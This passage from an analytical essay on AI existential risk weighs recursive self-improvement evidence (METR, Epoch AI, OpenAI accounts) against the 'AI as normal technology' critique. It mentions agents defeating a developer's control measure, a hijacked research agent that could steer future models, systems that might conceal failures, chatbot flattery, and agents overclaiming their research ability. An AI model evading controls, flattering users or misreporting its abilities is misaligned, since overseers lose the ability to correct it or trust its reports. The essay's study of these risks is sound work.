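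The misuse argument requires that somebody wants mass destruction, that an AI system helps them despite its developers' safeguards, that this help goes well beyond what they could have found elsewhere, and that the attack succeeds against people trying to prevent it. A model that programs well can do much of the work of a cyberattack, which consists largely of software. Coding skill helps much less with a biological attack, because the useful knowledge is biology and someone still has to handle living material in a laboratory. Literary skill contributes almost nothing to either, except where an attacker needs to deceive people.

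Most disasters of this kind would probably not be existential in the strict sense. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery. According to research they cite, a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Europe recovered after the Black Death killed a third of its people, and engineers could likewise restore a country's electricity after a cyberattack.

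The exceptions are a pathogen that killed everyone and an attack that helped a small group take power and keep it permanently. The second doesn't require mass death and would resemble the unbreakable dictatorship in Greaves's example. Either would be existential, but each requires much more than a single successful attack.

The two dangers can also combine inside AI companies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, much as a trusted employee does. Somebody who gained control of such an agent could subtly influence the AI systems the company builds next. The misuse would then produce misaligned systems, and their developers might not know.

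### From coding to faster AI research

Programmers build AI, so an AI system that programs well can help build its successor. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, calls this AI R&D automation in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026. AI agents write and run code, repair researchers' computer systems, and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

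This could create a feedback loop, because better AI can do more research, and more research can produce better AI. Researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement if it runs without any human involvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a system able to develop its own successor might come soon and would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*).

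The loop need not lead to an explosion. Suppose each generation of AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, and the first generation takes 12 months to build. If the next improvement requires 1.2 times as much research as the last, the time it takes changes by a factor of

1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8

so the following generations take 9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on. By this rule any number of generations would fit into five years, which is physically absurd, so something such as the supply of chips would have to slow the process down. If each improvement instead requires 1.8 times as much research as the last, the factor is 1.2, and the generations take 12 months, 14.4 and then 17.3. Progress slows down although AI helps more each time. Everything depends on whether ideas become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, and nobody knows the real numbers.

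The best evidence that AI already speeds up its own development comes from a METR study that found Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The 11-week study drew on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian report on the study, adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this figure uncertain. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. If the 80% figure is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

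METR found no conclusive evidence of obstacles that would slow progress over the next year. But it said that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself at the essential stages of training. So progress could speed up a lot while people still do the most important thinking.

OpenAI's account of its own models fits this. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the staff responsible for the early stage of training GPT-6 Astra attributed every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the same staff had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with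 all the ideas they named.

A few researchers' memories of who thought of what are weak evidence, and people may well overrate their own part. Still, a colleague who suggests the change that makes an idea work has made a real contribution, so the distinction between carrying out research and having ideas has begun to weaken. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. They evidently value it as an assistant, but the poll didn't cover whether it could replace them.

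An experiment by Epoch AI suggests more modest abilities. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could discover a new training method by themselves. They took a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and measured how much it improved performance. They then asked AI agents to find their own method that worked as well. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

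This test used only one breakthrough, and it is demanding, because most human researchers would also fail to match a chosen breakthrough on request. But the loop needs machines that can make discoveries of this kind. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that no publicly known AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. They say it is unclear how much AI speeds up research overall, because companies don't systematically report how much of the work they have automated or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

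Company leaders sound more confident. In *2027*, the newsletter writer therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which is far short of a machine designing its successor alone. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI. OpenAI says it doesn't intend its reports as a plan for full self-improvement, and it wants the law to require AI companies to publish such measurements.

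Even a partial speed-up affects the other arguments. The AI Security Institute warns that it could bring forward the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse, before anyone has had time to measure them and test safeguards. Carlsmith's hope of correction also depends on people having time to see early failures and respond before the next generation of systems arrives. Skill at coding could therefore matter even for dangers that seem unrelated to software, such as engineered pathogens.

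### AI as a normal technology

Many experts reject the takeover argument. The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and object to both hopeful and fearful accounts that treat AI like a separate species. Velikov's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives several of their reasons: success in tests is a poor guide to economic effects; people will adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous; and human power comes from tools, not raw intelligence, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically be more powerful.

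Carlsmith partly agrees about tools. He says that a single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But AI systems can use tools and invent new ones, and he considers this one of the main reasons advanced systems would be formidable. The argument shows that intelligence alone doesn't bring power, but it is much less reassuring about an intelligent system that people have connected to the internet, a bank account and a laboratory.

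Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people have many ways to control a system whose goals they can't fully trust. They can monitor and audit it, build in automatic shut-offs, and give it only the access that its task requires. If they are right, premise 3 could be true and premise 4 still false. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with the claims that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. (The AI Futures Project forecasts the development of AI and published the scenario *AI 2027*.)

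Events in 2026 offer some support for both sides. The agents in the Hugging Face incident defeated a form of control that their developers had relied on. But people noticed, and companies could learn from the failure, as airlines and chemical plants have learned from theirs. Normal technologies become safer this way. The process works only while failures remain small enough to survive and the systems aren't clever enough to conceal them.

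The point about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and courts, but weak for AI research. AI companies can use their own products immediately, without needing anyone's permission. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. So AI coding could quickly lead to better AI even if most of the economy changed slowly. Slow adoption elsewhere would still offer some protection later, because a system can't take control of power stations that nobody has connected it to.

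Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. It agrees with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that a country that slowed its defences would be in danger from adversaries who did not slow their attacks.

### A demand for evidence

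El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, objects that the case for existential risk from machines far more intelligent than people lacks evidence. Sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", he writes, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in a machine, or lethal misalignment that people could not correct. He was making this argument by the end of November 2025, having analysed the same risks that October in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025).

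He supports this with two trends. Performance improves smoothly as developers use more computing power, with no sudden acceleration. The yearly cost of AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. He infers that progress comes from people spending ever more money rather than from the machines themselves.

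The shrinking yearly gains on MMLU are weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that already answers most questions correctly can't keep gaining 16 points a year, however fast it is improving. The smooth curve is better evidence against a sudden leap, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one. El Louadi was right in 2025 that people had devised all the major advances of the period. A year later, METR's findings and the credit some OpenAI researchers give Codex make it harder to say that AI contributes nothing to its own progress, though they fall far short of the intelligence explosion that Good described.

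He also thinks that chatbots' flattery of their users counts against the takeover argument, since it suggests too much deference rather than a pursuit of power. That is true of today's chatbots, but their developers presumably wanted honest answers, and training produced flattery because people reward it. The flattery is a mild example of a system learning a goal that nobody intended, which is the starting point of the argument for misalignment.

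El Louadi divides risks into observable ones, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and speculative ones, such as takeover. He wants governments to concentrate on the observable ones. The AI Futures Project objects to setting aside a whole category of risk because it is speculative. It has a point, since nobody can observe an existential catastrophe and then prepare for it. Governments that prepared only for observable risks would never have prepared for a full-scale nuclear war. But people can observe the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and El Louadi is right to ask for evidence of those. Experiments like Owen and Bye's could provide it. If agents went from achieving 15% of a human discovery's gain to 100%, on many discoveries and not just one, automated AI research would no longer belong in his speculative category.
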